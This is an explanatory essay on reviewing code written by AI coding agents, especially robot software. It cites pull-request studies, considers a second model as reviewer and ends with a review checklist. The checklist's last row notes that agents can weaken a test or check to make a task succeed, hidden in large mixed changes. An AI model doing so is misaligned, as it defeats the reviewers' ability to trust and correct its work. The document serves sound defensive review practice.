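Human review is the usual safeguard for properties of the code that nobody has proved. The best evidence on how people review agents' code comes from pull requests in ordinary open-source software.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in early 2025, across 157 projects, with 567 that the same developers made without it. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Of those merged, 54.9% of the Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of the others needed no changes, a difference that could be due to chance.

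Of the 214 agent changes that people revised before merging, 102 needed bug fixes, which is about a fifth of all merged changes. Some of these fixes corrected overly optimistic error handling. In one case, a failed file operation produced only a warning, and the revision made it stop the program. The equivalent on a robot is a node that logs "no lidar data" and lets the robot keep driving.

A merge shows only that a maintainer accepted a change. The study did not test whether the 261 unmodified changes were correct, and half of all merged agent changes were merged within about an hour and a quarter. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues came closer to measuring correctness by tracing later repairs back to the changes that caused them. Rejection is also a poor measure of code quality, since maintainers closed 64% of the rejected agent changes without giving a reason.

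Acceptance rates also vary too much between agents to be a measure of quality. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and found merge rates from 43.0% for GitHub Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex. Only 7,408 of the pull requests (22%) drew a comment from a person. The median Codex pull request was open for 0.02 hours, or little more than a minute. Some developers may have read the code in the agent's own interface first, so the merge record doesn't show whether anyone reviewed it.

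### More code and less familiarity

Agents produce code faster than people can read it. Ilie and colleagues report that in the first Project Fetch experiment, the team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code as the team without it, and that some of this code was arguably a distraction from the task. A reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need more than 30 hours to read the roughly 10,000 lines that the team of four wrote in a day.

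Newer models may write less code, as Opus 4.7 did, but mixing several purposes in one change can also make it hard to review. In the Claude Code sample, 40% of the agent's pull requests served several purposes, compared with 12% of the human ones. A changed speed limit is easy to miss among renamed variables and new tests. A team can require a separate pull request for any change to a limit, a transform or a stop function.

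Review is also harder because reviewers know the code less well. Participants on both Project Fetch teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz about the robot's software library, but they never took one, so this is only an impression. Another team built an automated system for finding and repairing security flaws, with language models helping to write over 90% of the code. They found debugging significantly harder because they were less familiar with code they had not written.

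One of that team's bugs would be very dangerous on a robot. A function call was missing a parameter, which crashed the programs that were supposed to check each repair. The crashes were silent, so the system kept submitting unchecked repairs. If a robot arm's collision checker failed in the same way, the arm would keep moving normally with no protection against collisions.

### Review by a second model

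A second language model can read 10,000 lines of code in minutes without tiring. Reviewers can also give it narrow questions that people find tedious, such as which paths through the code reach a motor command without passing the speed limiter.

An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. Models learn from much the same public code, so the reviewer may also fail to flag a queue length of 10. Neither model has the camera's mounting position unless someone supplies the measurement.

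Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of defects depend on facts that are not in the code, so reviewers cannot find them, and that each reviewer independently misses 20% of the rest. One reviewer then misses 28% of all defects, two miss 13.6%, and five miss just over 10%. A sixth reviewer would add almost nothing, but measuring the robot and its surroundings could reveal some of the remaining defects. Extra reviewers help even less if they tend to overlook the same things.

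A detection rate, the share of known defects that a reviewer finds, would settle much of the dispute, but the available measurements are of other things. An earlier study that Watanabe, Li and colleagues cite found that developers responded to 30.7% of ChatGPT's code review suggestions with scepticism or disagreement. This is a rough measure of wasted attention, from an older model. The model that graded Uddin's safety scripts did well, but it had workplace safety rules to grade against.

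The most encouraging result comes from Qin and colleagues, who used an AI agent to check their own work. They gave it only the public identity of each module, without describing the bug or the contract they had written. The agent looked up the published interfaces and filled in the relevant fields from scratch. It confirmed 20 of the checker's successful predictions and overturned three. Those three reversals helped lower the ROS 2 score from 71% to 62%. In one of them, the researchers had recorded two robot arms as competing for the same joints when each arm used its own. The number of errors the agent missed is unknown.

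This check probably worked because the agent went back to the published interfaces and never saw the answer it was checking. A reviewing model that reads the author's explanation along with the code is much less likely to disagree. For robot code, the reviewing model should also get information that the author may have lacked, such as the robot's manual, the measured camera position and the speeds allowed near people.

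To measure the detection rate on its own code, a team can plant faults in it, as in mutation testing, and count how many the model reports. The test should also include unmodified code, to count false alarms. By the rule for clean records given earlier, a model that finds all of 30 planted faults could still miss one in ten faults of that kind.

### A checklist for reviewing robot code

A reviewer with limited time should start with the code that can move the robot or stop it.

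| Question | Defect class | Reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Does a manual or a measurement confirm the unit, sign and frame of every number that passes between modules? | Units and frames | Contracts match when both modules use the right name for the wrong geometry |
| Can any other program command the same joints or wheels? | Interfaces | Two senders of velocity commands nearly halted a simulated robot and turned it off course |
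| Does any callback do slow work, or wait for a reply, on the thread that sends or stops motion? | Timing and concurrency | `PersonFollower` sends three commands a second instead of 50, and the frozen service call disables the stop |
| How old can the sensor data be, counted from when the sensor took it? | Timing | Images up to 1.3 seconds old add 1.3 metres to the stopping distance at 1 metre per second |
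| Does every path to a motion command pass the speed limit, including retries and error handlers? | Safety limits | Tests miss the unlimited retry, and reviewers often had to correct agents' error handling |
| Where did each limit come from, and does it suit the tool and the people nearby? | Safety limits | A proof or a test can confirm that the code enforces 1 metre per second, even beside someone's face |
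| If this program or its safety check crashes silently, what stops the robot? | Missing protection | A crashed check let unchecked repairs through, and the Therac-25 had no independent interlock |
| Does the change also edit a test, a limit or a stop function? | Any of these | Agents can weaken a check to make a task succeed, and large mixed changes hide it |
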